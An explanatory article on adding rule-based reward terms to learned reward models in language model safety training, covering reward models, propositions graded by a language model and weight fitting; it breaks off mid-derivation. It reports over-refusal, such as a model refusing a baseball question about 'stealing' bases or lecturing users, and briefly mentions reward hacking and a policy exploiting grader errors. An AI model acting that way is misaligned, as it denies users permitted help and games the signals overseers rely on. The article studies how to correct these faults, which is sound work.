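# Rule-based reward terms added to learned reward models in language model safety training

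## Why learned reward models misjudge refusals and tone, and what a rule term adds

A rule-based reward term is a correction to a chat model's training signal, meant to make the model decline the requests it should decline and answer the rest, in an acceptable tone. The training signal usually comes from a reward model, a neural network trained on human judgements of which of two responses is better. The developer writes rules for how the chat model should respond to different kinds of request, has another language model grade each response against them, and adds a weighted sum of the grades to the reward model's score. OpenAI has used the technique since it launched GPT-4 in 2023, according to its *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) published the full method in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*.

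### From comparisons to a trained policy

After pretraining, a language model can continue text, but it does not reliably answer questions or decline them. Developers usually turn it into an assistant with the method that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used for OpenAI's InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Lambert (2025) explains this method in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write examples of good responses and the model learns to imitate them.

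Next comes the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and showed them between four and nine responses to the same prompt, which the contractors ranked. The reward model reads a prompt x and a response y and outputs one number, r(x, y). To fit it, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns paired comparisons into scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

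Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A score difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the network so that the responses people chose score above those they rejected.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model in training, known as the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities towards whatever scored well. The quantity to maximise is

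average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref is the model it started from, and the KL divergence measures how far the first has drifted from the second. The coefficient β sets the price of drifting. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for paying it: the reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Reward hacking, meaning a rise in the measured reward with no improvement in what the reward was meant to measure, becomes easier the further the policy wanders.

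Two algorithms dominate this stage. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, trains an extra network to predict the reward and limits the size of each update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the extra network by sampling several responses to each prompt and comparing each response's reward with the group's average. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) uses GRPO with eight responses per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.001. Its reward on harmless prompts averages a general reward model's score and a language model judge's score, so OpenAI is not alone in mixing learned and graded rewards.

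One property of this pipeline matters for everything that follows. Only the differences between rewards for responses to the *same prompt* have any effect. Suppose someone adds to every reward an amount f(x) that depends on the prompt alone. In the Bradley–Terry formula f(x) appears on both sides of the subtraction and vanishes. It vanishes in reinforcement learning too. Rafailov and colleagues write the best possible policy under the KL penalty as

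π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding f(x) multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, and the policy stays as it was. Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another makes the point plainer:

π*(y₁ | x) / π*(y₂ | x) = [ π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ] · exp( ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ) / β )

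A refusal's score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same request. If a reward model gives equally low scores to every response to a request for bomb-making instructions, it does not train the policy to refuse. It has to score a refusal above the instructions, and a brief, polite refusal above a preachy one.

### Where the learned score goes wrong

Mu and colleagues trained one model on human comparisons that included safety data. When they asked it for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in a baseball game, it apologised and said it could not assist, presumably partly because of the word "stealing". This is over-refusal, which means refusing a request that the developer's own rules say to answer. A second model, trained only on comparisons of helpfulness, answered the baseball question sensibly. When asked for a way to make a bomb, it declined, as it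 should, but added that it did not *want* to help, explained its role, and offered assistance with anything that did not threaten people's lives. That response contains nothing dangerous, but its tone is wrong, and Mu and colleagues classified it as a "Bad Judgy Refusal".

Both faults can appear in one reply. In an example from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), an early GPT-4 declined to help a user find cheap cigarettes, then warned them about the health effects of smoking.

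Some of this misjudgement starts with the people who supply the comparisons. In one of Mu and colleagues' experiments, annotators ranked responses to messages about self-harm, and some favoured responses that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is no use to someone outside the US. When the instructions leave a point open, annotators fall back on their own sense of what is good, and the reward model then learns that sense as if it were the policy. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI also attributes undesired behaviour on both safe and unsafe requests to underspecified instructions for labellers.

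Even good instructions can produce a bad reward model if the examples come in the wrong proportions. Mu and colleagues' first human-data model, after reinforcement learning, refused every prompt in the evaluation set that it should have answered (and earned a perfect safety score). They traced the failure to the comparisons for safe prompts. They had asked annotators to collect varied responses but had not said how often a refusal should appear among the bad ones, and only a third of the safe prompts came with such an example. Refusals therefore appeared as good responses about three times as often as they appeared as bad ones. Although the safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data, they led it to score refusals of safe prompts almost as high as helpful answers, which gave the policy little reason to answer. The researchers repaired the data by hand, replacing one of the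 weaker responses to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50, and trained again, which produced the model that would not discuss baseball.

A reward model fitted only to helpfulness comparisons, or helpful-only reward model, has a different gap in its training data, which contain no unsafe requests. Mu and colleagues tested theirs on prompts that called for refusal, each paired with an ideal refusal, some flawed refusals and a response containing the forbidden material. As the gap would suggest, the scores did not separate the three kinds of response.

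More comparisons of the same sort may also not fully solve the problem. In *Lecture 8*, a companion to the RLHF Book, Lambert points out that preferences drift, depend on framing and have many dimensions, which the reward model has to reduce to one number. Judgements of tone are likely to suffer as a result. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models rely too heavily on surface features of style, depart from human judgement when they do, and pick up this reliance from their training data. Fine-tuning on pairs of responses designed to correct it lowered the average rate of disagreement with people by 6.9%, a small improvement.

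The labels may also be less reliable than they look. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), dropping the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Those annotators rated harm rather than ranking refusals, so the figure does not carry over directly, but a person has to judge harm before deciding whether a refusal was called for. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They were told to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, and the researchers left the conflict between these priorities for later work.

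Over-refusal has persisted through several generations of models. Kim and Kumar (2026) describe it as a common result of safety training and find that teaching models to reason before they answer only partly removes it. To correct such a fault through the reward model, or to change what the chat model should refuse, a developer has to relabel old comparisons or buy new ones, and often learns whether the change worked only after another round of reinforcement learning.

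### The additive correction

Mu and colleagues leave the reward model alone and add something to its output:

R_tot(x, y) = R_rm(x, y) + Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

R_rm is the score from the base reward model, a general model learned from preference comparisons. The sum is the rule term. The policy trains only on R_tot, the combined reward.

The rule term starts from two documents. A content policy classifies the requests that count as unsafe, and a behaviour policy specifies how the model should respond to each kind. Mu and colleagues use three response types. A *hard refusal* gives a brief apology and says the model can't help. A *soft refusal*, which they use for self-harm, declines with sympathy for the user's emotional state. *Compliance* is a full answer. The developer breaks these requirements into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response such as "contains judgmental language"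 or "contains a short apology". A language model called the grader reads the prompt and the response and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Each probability becomes a feature, φᵢ. Other features combine several propositions into a class, for instance the probability that the response is an ideal one of its type. The weight wᵢ sets how much a feature raises or lowers the reward. There are between 18 and 23 features, depending on the response type, so the rule term has far fewer adjustable parameters than a reward model.

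Invented numbers show how it works. Suppose the base reward model gives the baseball refusal 0.4 and a decent answer 0.2, so that training favours the refusal. The grader puts the probability that the response refuses at 0.97 for the refusal and 0.02 for the answer, and on prompts that call for compliance this feature has a weight of −2. The refusal's combined reward is 0.4 − 1.94 = −1.54. The answer's is 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.16. What had been a lead of 0.2 for the refusal is now a lead of 1.7 for the answer. The rule term did not need to be large in any absolute sense; it needed to exceed the base reward model's error on that prompt. A feature with the same value for every response to a prompt would have changed nothing, for the reason given earlier. (The paper also lists a weight w₀, though the sum starts at 1. Nothing hangs on it, because a constant cancels.)

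Suppose the grader gives identical feature values to two answers to the baseball question, one clear and one muddled. The rule term adds the same amount to both, so the base reward model alone decides between them. Rafailov and colleagues' formula shows this exactly. If R_tot replaces r, the best policy under the combined reward is the best policy under the base reward with each response's probability multiplied by exp( Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(x, y) / β ) and the results rescaled to sum to one. Responses with equal rule scores therefore keep the relative odds that the base reward gave them. Actual training stops short of this optimum, so the formula is only a guide, but it is consistent with OpenAI's stated aim of making the rule term just strong enough to enforce the safety preferences while leaving qualities such as writing style to the reward model.

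Mu and colleagues say their method needs only a small amount of human data, which they used to tune and check the grader's prompts. They labelled 518 responses themselves, marking each proposition true or false. They fitted the rule term's weights to synthetic comparisons instead. For each of roughly 6,700 prompts, a language model wrote four responses of different quality, and the written rules determined their ranking. For a hard refusal, the four were one ideal response, two with flaws such as a judgmental tone, and one containing the forbidden content. Annotators' preferences between responses therefore enter only through the base reward model. If the weights reward the wrong thing, the places to check are the rules, the grader and the synthetic responses.

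### From Sparrow to the published method

Scoring a chat model against separate written rules predates GPT-4. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained a dialogue agent called Sparrow with 23 rules, including "Do not make statements which are threatening" and a ban on financial advice. They showed a participant one rule, asked them to try to make Sparrow break it, and then asked whether it had. They used the answers as labels to train a rule reward model, a classifier that takes a dialogue and the text of a rule and estimates the probability that the agent broke the rule. They trained a separate preference reward model on people's choices between responses.

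During reinforcement learning, the reward was the preference score plus the mean of the rule scores, with some programmed rewards for valid and concise replies. Because the preference and rule models produced numbers on different scales, Glaese and colleagues normalised each by its running mean and standard deviation before adding them. They did not fit weights to determine how large the penalty for a broken rule should be relative to the preference score.

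Sparrow provided good evidence for splitting "harmful" into specific rules. Two raters judging the same dialogues agreed more when asked whether the agent had broken any specific rule than when asked whether it had been harmful in general (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53 against 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A classifier that took the rules one at a time also detected violations better than a general one trained on the same dialogues (area under the curve of 0.85 against 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing). The test was small, with 538 dialogues in all.

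It also showed that training on preferences alone made people like the agent's responses much more but made the agent break the rules more often. Adding the rule scores reduced violations, and people still preferred the agent to the prompted baseline by a wide margin. The finished system broke the targeted rule in 8% of adversarial conversations. The agent did not improve on five rules, including those on stereotypes, insults and medical advice. Glaese and colleagues suspected several causes. They had collected less data on those rules to spare the raters, and many of the people who supplied preferences had never worked on the rule tasks and may have picked rule-breaking responses without knowing it. If the second explanation is right, the preference model rewards what the rules forbid because many of its annotators had never had to think about the rules, which is the same problem as in the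 US hotline example.

Human labelling was the expensive part of Sparrow, with more than 14,000 annotated conversations by Mu and colleagues' count. For GPT-4, OpenAI replaced the trained rule model with GPT-4 itself, used as a zero-shot classifier, which receives instructions but no worked examples. The GPT-4 report calls this a rule-based reward model. It reads the policy's response, a rubric written by a person and, optionally, the prompt, then sorts the response into a class. The report's example has four classes: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style such as an evasive one, a response with disallowed content, and a safe response that does not refuse. Training rewarded GPT-4 for refusing prompts known to ask for harmful content and for not refusing prompts known to be safe.

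The sample rubric in the report shows how precisely a developer could specify tone. Its options run from A to R, and a refusal earns an A only if it opens its apology with "I", avoids the word "we", gives no reasons and mentions no policies or laws. OpenAI also had its models rewrite forbidden requests into near-identical permitted ones, and used the classifiers to make sure that GPT-4 did not refuse these.

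The GPT-4 report says little about how OpenAI combined the classifiers' rewards with the reward model's. OpenAI rewrote some of the reward model's training data where it conflicted with the rules, and computed the best weights for the classifiers "to overcome undesired preferences of the RM [reward model]". The main idea of the later paper is already here, since it also takes the base reward model's errors into account when choosing the weights, but the report does not explain the computation. It also does not measure the classifiers' effect separately. GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but OpenAI attributes this to all of its safety measures together, including new demonstrations and comparisons from labellers who had tried to get around the safeguards.

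Mu and colleagues filled in most of what was missing. They ask the grader a separate yes-or-no question about each proposition instead of asking for one multiple-choice verdict, because they found that language models classify narrow points more accurately than they apply a long policy all at once. They give the grader worked examples as well as instructions, and they use its probabilities as features instead of reducing them to a single class. They fit the weights with the base reward model's score already in the sum, so that the combined reward, not the rule term alone, has to rank the responses correctly. They also released code and sample data for fitting the weights.

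## Turning a written policy into rules that a model can grade

Before a model can grade a refusal, people have to decide which requests should be refused. Mu and colleagues assume that stakeholders have already agreed on this and written a content policy and a behaviour policy, and they leave the design of those policies outside the scope of their paper. For their experiments, they wrote a simplified content policy covering erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and they note that a production policy would have to cover many other kinds of harm.

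Mu and colleagues divide these four areas into nine categories, and the behaviour policy assigns each category a response type. A request for malware calls for a hard refusal. A user who says they want to end their life, or asks how to do it, should get a soft refusal. Every area also has a category for requests that touch on a harmful subject but are fine to answer, a region the researchers call the safety boundary. The model should comply with these requests, such as labelling a text as sexual or writing a story in which the main character dies by suicide. If the policy listed only requests to refuse, the rules would not discourage the model from refusing similar but harmless ones.

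### Propositions, roles and classes

A team working with human annotators would turn these policies into scoring instructions. Mu and colleagues give a simplified example on a scale from 1 to 7, in which a short apology with a statement of inability scores 7, each flaw lowers the score by a point, and a response containing the forbidden material scores 1. For a language model to do the grading, they break such instructions into 21 propositions, which range from narrow ones, such as whether the response insults the user, to broad ones, such as whether it answers the request completely and accurately.

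The same trait can be right in one reply and wrong in another, so each proposition has a role that depends on the response type. A selection shows the pattern:

| Proposition | Hard refusal | Soft refusal | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a short apology | required | not used | feature only |
| States inability to comply | required | desired | feature only |
| Adds content beyond a brief refusal | must be absent | not used | not used |
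| Apology acknowledges the user's emotional state | not used | required | feature only |
| Encourages professional help | undesired | required | feature only |
| Provides resources such as web links | not used | better absent | not used |
| Fully complies | unacceptable | not used | desired |
| Contains judgmental language | unacceptable | unacceptable | feature only |
| Refers to a policy, law or ethical code | undesired | undesired | undesired |
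| Contains disallowed content | disallowed | disallowed | disallowed |

A "feature only" proposition doesn't help define any class of response, but the grader still scores it, and the score can be given a weight. The refusal feature in the earlier baseball example is one.

(OpenAI's web article on the method has a simplified table in which a helpful, compliant answer is "ideal" under the heading of soft refusals. The paper gives the same rules for compliance, so OpenAI probably put the wrong heading on the column.)

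The annotators' instructions left open whether a response should include the US hotline number. Under the rules in the soft-refusal column, a soft refusal is better without specific resources, but it has to encourage the user to seek professional help. In one of Mu and colleagues' examples, the policy trained only for helpfulness replied sympathetically to a question about suicide and included the US number, so they rated the reply "Less Good". The policy trained on human safety data gave no number, but its reply got the same rating because it suggested only that the user reach out to "someone" and didn't mention professional help.

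The roles sort responses into five classes, which are the same for all three response types:

- **Ideal:** the desired behaviour, with no disallowed content.
- **Minimum acceptable style:** the desired behaviour, with some flaws of style.
- **Unacceptable completion:** the wrong behaviour, but logical and free of disallowed content.
- **Illogical completion:** a reply that doesn't follow from the conversation.
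- **Disallowed completion:** a reply with disallowed content anywhere in it.

The grader's answers are probabilities, so a response belongs to each class to some degree. For each class, Mu and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the attached propositions, then rescale the results for the five classes to sum to one. They describe this only in outline, so the example below uses a simple version with invented numbers. It compares two responses to the bomb request, the "Bad Judgy Refusal" and a plain "My apologies, but I cannot help with that request."

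| Proposition | Role in a hard refusal | Judgmental reply | Plain reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short apology | required | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Inability to comply | required | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Additional content | must be absent | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Claims human emotions or opinions | undesired | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Judgmental language | unacceptable | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Illogical continuation | illogical | 0.02 | 0.02 |
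| Disallowed content | disallowed | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Hard refusals use eight more propositions, which can stay at zero here. The probability that the judgmental reply meets all three requirements is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.10, or about 0.095, because it almost certainly contains additional content. Multiplying by 0.30 (no judgmental language), 0.40 (no claim to emotions) and 0.97 (neither illogical nor disallowed) gives a probability of about 0.01 that the reply is ideal. If a missing requirement or an unacceptable trait is enough to make a reply unacceptable, the probability that this reply is unacceptable is about 0.94. The probability that the plain reply is ideal is 0.86.

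All of these numbers enter the rule term. Hard refusals use 15 propositions, soft refusals 18 and compliance 13. The five class probabilities bring the totals to 20, 23 and 18 features. Mu and colleagues say the classes are optional and mainly help to organise the propositions, but they also give the rule term a feature that reflects whether all the requirements are met together. The probability of "ideal" is a product, so one failed requirement brings it close to zero, whereas in a weighted sum of separate propositions a good apology can make up for a judgmental remark.

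Multiplication also has drawbacks. It treats the propositions as independent, though insults and judgmental language are plainly related, and it compounds small uncertainties. If the grader gave each of 15 correct answers a probability of 0.95, the product would be only 0.46.

### How the grader answers

The prompt for each proposition describes the relevant policy, gives a few worked examples and tells the grader to output only "yes" or "no". The grader is a language model, so it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Mu and colleagues use the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to estimate how likely the proposition is to be true. If "yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "no" has 0.20, for instance, the estimate is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75.

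The reward can change gradually, which a bare verdict would not allow. A refusal that becomes slightly less preachy gets a slightly higher reward, even if the grader would have labeled both versions "judgmental".

A grader's score of 0.75 can be read as a real probability only if the grader is calibrated, meaning that the proposition is true for about three quarters of the responses given that score. Mu and colleagues don't report a test of this. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the calibration of Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers and writes no text. Its probabilities were calibrated on two sets of yes-or-no criteria, one for chemistry answers and one for a chatbot's health advice. This is encouraging, but Jev is built for this task, and a general language model prompted for "yes" or "no" may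 do worse. When a feature enters the rule term by itself, the fitted weights can correct for some miscalibration. Correction is harder for the class features, which are products of several miscalibrated numbers.

Mu and colleagues used a grader that had been through supervised fine-tuning on helpful conversations only, with no safety training. They found that it labelled disallowed content with higher precision than a model with safety training, which means that a larger share of the responses it flagged really contained such content. They don't explain why. A plausible reason is that safety training makes a model too likely to flag anything near a harmful topic, and a grader with that tendency would pass it on to the model being trained.

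### The gold set

The researchers checked the grader's accuracy by comparing its answers with their own labels for a gold set of 518 responses. A language model had generated the conversations to cover the safety categories and propositions. The set has 268 responses for compliance, 132 for hard refusals and 118 for soft refusals, divided into 351 for training and 167 for testing.

Mu and colleagues revised the grading prompts one proposition at a time. They ran each prompt on the gold responses, read the mistakes, edited the description or examples to fix them, and ran it again, often for a few rounds. A better prompt improves every later score. They compare this process with human annotation, which requires weekly audits and where a gap in the instructions may mean throwing data away or collecting it again.

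Models make too many of the same mistakes for a second model to be a reliable check on the first, even though it would cost less than human labeling. Rao and Callison-Burch examined Jev's most confident errors and found that 96% of the verdicts from three language-model judges repeated them, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Agreement between two model graders is therefore weak evidence that either is right, and a small set of human labels is hard to replace.

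The responses in the gold set are synthetic, but during reinforcement learning the grader has to judge responses from the model being trained, which change as training goes on. A grading prompt that works well on the gold set may therefore fail on a style of reply that the set doesn't include.

### Accuracy and grader size

Mu and colleagues tested graders of four sizes, the largest comparable in size to GPT-4. The table gives each grader's approximate training compute relative to the largest, its mean accuracy on the gold set, and the ranking error rate after the fitted rule term was added to the base reward. The ranking error rate is the share of comparisons between an ideal response and a flawed response to the same prompt in which the flawed one scores higher.

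| Grader | Relative compute | Mean accuracy | Errors, hard refusal | Errors, soft refusal | Errors, compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% | 5.2% | 23.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The smallest grader does worse than a coin toss, perhaps because it gives nearly every response the same answer. It scores 7.4% on disallowed content, 5.6% on statements of inability and 2.9% on threatening language, while the next size up scores 92.5%, 94.4% and 97.6%. The two graders' scores on each proposition add up to almost exactly 100%, as they would if one nearly always answered "yes" and the other nearly always "no". That second grader's 97.6% on threatening language therefore probably shows only that threats are rare in the gold set. The large grader's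 99.6% is better, but by less than it seems. For rare traits, a developer should look separately at how many real cases the grader catches and how many of the responses it flags don't have the trait.

The large grader is least accurate on "fully complies" (82.9%), followed by "prescribes solutions" (86.2%), "gentle encouragement for help" (87.9%) and "additional content" (88.8%). Mu and colleagues give margins of error of about 1.5 points for these figures, which looks too narrow for some propositions. For the propositions used only for soft refusals, every percentage matches a whole number out of 116, close to the 118 soft refusals in the gold set. If that is the real sample, the margin on "prescribes solutions" is about three points.

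The effect of such mistakes on the reward depends on their pattern. An error that raises the score of every response to a prompt equally has no effect, since only differences between responses matter. Random errors add noise, which training can average out. Errors do more damage when they correlate with some trait of the writing. Suppose "fully complies" has a weight of 1.5, and the grader gives 0.9 to a confident answer that leaves out an important step and 0.6 to a plainer one that includes it. The worse answer gains 0.45 over the better one, which the base reward model has to outweigh. A policy trained for long enough may learn to exploit such a pattern.

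The consequences of a mistake about full compliance also differ by response type. For hard refusals, the grader's separate check for disallowed content, which is right 96.9% of the time, can catch the mistake. For harmless requests, "fully complies" is the only proposition labeled "desired", so the main safeguard is the base reward model.

Mu and colleagues also trained a medium-sized policy with each grader. Safety stayed about the same, and over-refusals fell as grader size increased. The style of hard refusals was good with the smallest graders, worse with mid-sized ones and good again with the largest. Mu and colleagues suggest that small graders mostly encourage refusing, so the policy produces many refusals during training and learns to write them well. They suggest that a somewhat better grader makes the policy refuse less often but can't yet distinguish good refusals from poor ones.

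The accuracy figures by proposition fit this account. The medium grader is only 29.1% accurate on "inability to comply" and 10.1% on "additional content", two of the three requirements for a hard refusal, but it produced ranking errors in only 0.6% of hard-refusal comparisons. Fitting the weights can correct for a consistently wrong grader by giving the misleading feature a negative weight. This correction worked on the synthetic responses but apparently didn't carry over fully to the replies the policy wrote in training. A low ranking error is therefore not enough to show that training with a grader will produce good style.

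### One question at a time

The sample rubric for the classifier that OpenAI used for GPT-4 already contained an early form of the propositions. It opened with three yes-or-no questions (whether the message was a refusal, whether it gave reasons and whether it contained harmful content), and each lettered option stood for a combination of answers. Three questions have eight possible combinations, but the 15 propositions for hard refusals have 32,768, too many to list as options. OpenAI also had the classifier write its letter before its explanation, so the explanation could not improve the choice.

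Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested both points in *RubricEval*, using criteria for following instructions. GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the "yes" and "no" cases, was 82.2% when it judged each criterion in a separate call and 70.4% when it judged the whole checklist at once. For Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller model, the figures were 77.4% and 69.9%. Both models reasoned in writing before each verdict. Without this reasoning, their accuracy on separately judged criteria fell by 6.7 and 8.4 points, respectively.

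The gap between the two formats is probably somewhat inflated, because Pan and colleagues built the benchmark by having four models judge whole checklists and dropping every criterion on which the models agreed. This left the cases that are hard to grade with a checklist. The result still supports Mu and colleagues' choice of separate questions, but it counts against having the grader answer immediately. Reasoning first would probably make its judgments of the propositions more accurate, but it would have to generate a paragraph for each of 15 questions about every response.

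Pan and colleagues also found that most judges did worse than usual on task completion and on general quality requirements, which lack clear-cut criteria. "Fully complies" is the same kind of proposition, so a badly written prompt is probably not the only reason for its low score.

Separate questions also keep the grader from making trade-offs. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave judge models correct criteria written by people and had them choose between two responses. In one case, the judge identified that a response failed a mandatory requirement but chose it anyway for its better explanation. In another, both responses broke an essential rule, and the judge just counted how many items each had satisfied. With a rule term, the grader grades each trait separately and a fixed formula combines the results, so the developer's priorities are preserved. The drawback, as Shan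 and Shao (2026) point out in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, is that separate judgements can miss how criteria interact. The class features capture some of these interactions, but only those that the rules anticipate.

Yes-or-no questions also seem easier to grade than finer scales. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) measured how well language-model judges agreed with people on criteria for long research reports. The macro F1 score, an average over the possible answers in which 1 is perfect, was between 0.72 and 0.76 with two possible answers and between 0.53 and 0.57 when the judge could also give partial credit. Part of the drop occurs because chance agreement is less likely with three options than with two. With yes-or-no questions, the grader's probability still gives the rule term some of the gradation that partial credit would have provided.

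The main objection to asking many small questions is the number of calls. In Shan and Shao's accounting, scoring K criteria explicitly takes K calls per response, while a holistic judgement takes one. Fixed rules reduce the processing each call needs, because their text is the same every time and the computer can reuse stored work. Decision models like Jev may remove much of the remaining cost, because they answer all the criteria in one request. Rao and Callison-Burch found that ordinary language-model judges cost between 16 and 357 times as much. Jev and a second model of the same type were each significantly less accurate than those judges in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. None of the tests concerned refusals, so a developer would need to check such a model against a gold set before using it.

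### Fixed rules or a rubric for each prompt

Much of the work since 2024 has instead used a new list of criteria for each prompt. Shan and Shao place the options on a scale from a constitution, which is a set of general principles fixed before any prompt is seen, to a rubric written for a single prompt. Mu and colleagues' rules are close to the constitution end, because the prompt determines only which of three sets of rules applies.

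A rubric for a single prompt can include requirements too specific for any general rule. For the baseball question, it might require advice on reading the pitcher's movements. A general rule such as "fully complies" is hard to judge partly because the grader must work out what a complete answer would include. It is hard to find people to write thousands of rubrics, so developers usually have a model write them.

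Rubrics written by models have performed badly on safety. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,147 pairs of responses in which the worse one often looked better because it was longer, neater or more confident. Gemini 3 Flash picked the better response 58.0% of the time using its own rubrics and 85.3% of the time using rubrics that people had written from the prompt alone. On the safety pairs, systems scored between 25% and 39% with model-written rubrics, below the 50% expected from guessing, and between 89% and 95% with human-written ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to refusals, because the human rubrics specified when to decline and the models' rubrics rarely did.

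These pairs were chosen to be difficult, and only about 80 of them concern safety, so the exact figures should be treated with caution. But a gap of more than 50 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Writing more criteria didn't help much either. The model-written lists included between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and most of their items matched none of them.

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a model a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt and have it write criteria that explain the difference. The criteria are split into hard rules (explicit demands of the prompt) and principles (broader qualities such as sound reasoning). They keep a rubric only if a judge using it picks the response that was originally preferred. A reward model trained on the remaining rubrics beat others of its size by 8.4% on average.

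This filter can be a problem for correcting refusals because it keeps the criteria that agree with the preference labels, which may be the source of the error. If annotators preferred the reply with the US hotline number, the filter would keep a rubric that rewarded that reply and discard one that penalised it. AutoRule, a later method that extracts general rules from preference data, can have the same problem. Mu and colleagues' rules come from the policy, so they can contradict the annotators.

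The choice also affects how large a grader the developer needs. In Shan and Shao's EvoLM, which revises its rubrics during training, graders with 1.7 billion parameters led to better policies than graders with up to 32 billion. The rubric generator had to write more precise criteria for the small graders, and those criteria made a better reward. Mu and colleagues found that the largest grader did best, but they used the same propositions for every size, so weaker graders never got easier questions.

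For refusals and tone, the evidence favours a short list of human-written rules, because the organisation decides how its model should decline, that decision applies to thousands of prompts, and models are poor at guessing it. Rubrics for individual prompts are more promising for grading the content of a helpful answer, which Mu and colleagues leave mostly to the base reward model.

### Giving a prompt the wrong response type

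To apply these rules, the developer must know which set each prompt calls for. Mu and colleagues used an automatic moderation model to decide this, and compared its labels with those of human annotators. The two agreed on 85% of the prompts that the model had marked for compliance, 90% of those marked for hard refusal and 96% of those marked for soft refusal. At these rates, they would disagree on about 700 of the 5,871 training prompts, or 12%. The comparison doesn't show which label was right when they disagreed.

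These errors can occur even when the grader is accurate. Suppose the moderation model marks the baseball question for hard refusal because it contains the word "stealing". The grader then correctly identifies one response as an apology and refusal and another as full compliance, but the rule term rewards the refusal and penalises the compliant answer. A mistaken response type can reverse the whole ranking in this way, while an error in judging one proposition distorts only that feature and the classes built on it. The gold set can't reveal the problem because its labels describe responses, so a developer has to check a sample of the prompt labels separately.

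Mislabelled prompts are more likely to bring back over-refusal than to let harmful answers through. If the system marks a harmful request for compliance, the compliance rules still penalise disallowed content, so the grader can catch the mistake. But if it marks a harmless request for hard refusal, a good answer counts as unacceptable and no other rule rewards it.

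## Fitting the weights

In the baseball example, the refusal feature had a weight of −2, a number chosen only to show the arithmetic. Real weights are hard to guess because the right size for a penalty depends on how strongly the base reward model favours the penalised behaviour. Mu and colleagues first decide how responses should rank, then use an optimiser to find weights that make the combined reward rank them that way.

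### Making the comparisons

Mu and colleagues generate the four synthetic responses for each prompt (one ideal, two flawed and one unacceptable) with a model trained only for helpfulness, presumably because a safety-trained model would often decline to write forbidden content. The propositions describe each flaw in plain words, so the researchers can reuse them as instructions, for example to request a refusal that is both judgmental and illogical. They choose the flaws at random, which produces a variety of bad refusals.

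A model told to write a judgmental refusal may write a civil one instead, which would then enter the data with the wrong rank. Mu and colleagues therefore check each response with the grader, a moderation model and other language-model filters, and resample if it lacks the intended traits. If the rules rank the two flawed responses equally, each prompt gives five ordered pairs, so the 5,871 training prompts yield about 30,000 comparisons. They hold out another 880 prompts for testing. The ideal responses also serve as demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning.

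The grader used for this filtering also supplies the features, so the responses that remain are mostly ones it classifies correctly. If the grader doesn't detect that a refusal is condescending, the refusal fails the check and a new sample replaces it. The held-out responses were filtered the same way, but the policy's replies during training are not, so error rates on the synthetic data probably understate the error rates during training.

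### A loss with the base reward inside

For each pair in which the rules rank response y_a above response y_b, Mu and colleagues compute a hinge loss and average it over all pairs:

L(w) = average of max( 0, 1 + R_tot(x, y_b) − R_tot(x, y_a) )

The hinge loss on a pair is zero when the better response leads by at least 1. Below that, the loss equals the shortfall, so a lead of 0.3 gives a loss of 0.7 and a deficit of 0.5 gives a loss of 1.5. Making the weights larger than needed for a lead of 1 doesn't reduce the hinge loss, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss used for reward models keeps falling slightly however wide the lead becomes.

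R_tot contains the base reward, and separating the two parts shows why that matters. The loss on a pair is zero when

Σᵢ wᵢ [ φᵢ(x, y_a) − φᵢ(x, y_b) ] ≥ 1 − [ R_rm(x, y_a) − R_rm(x, y_b) ]

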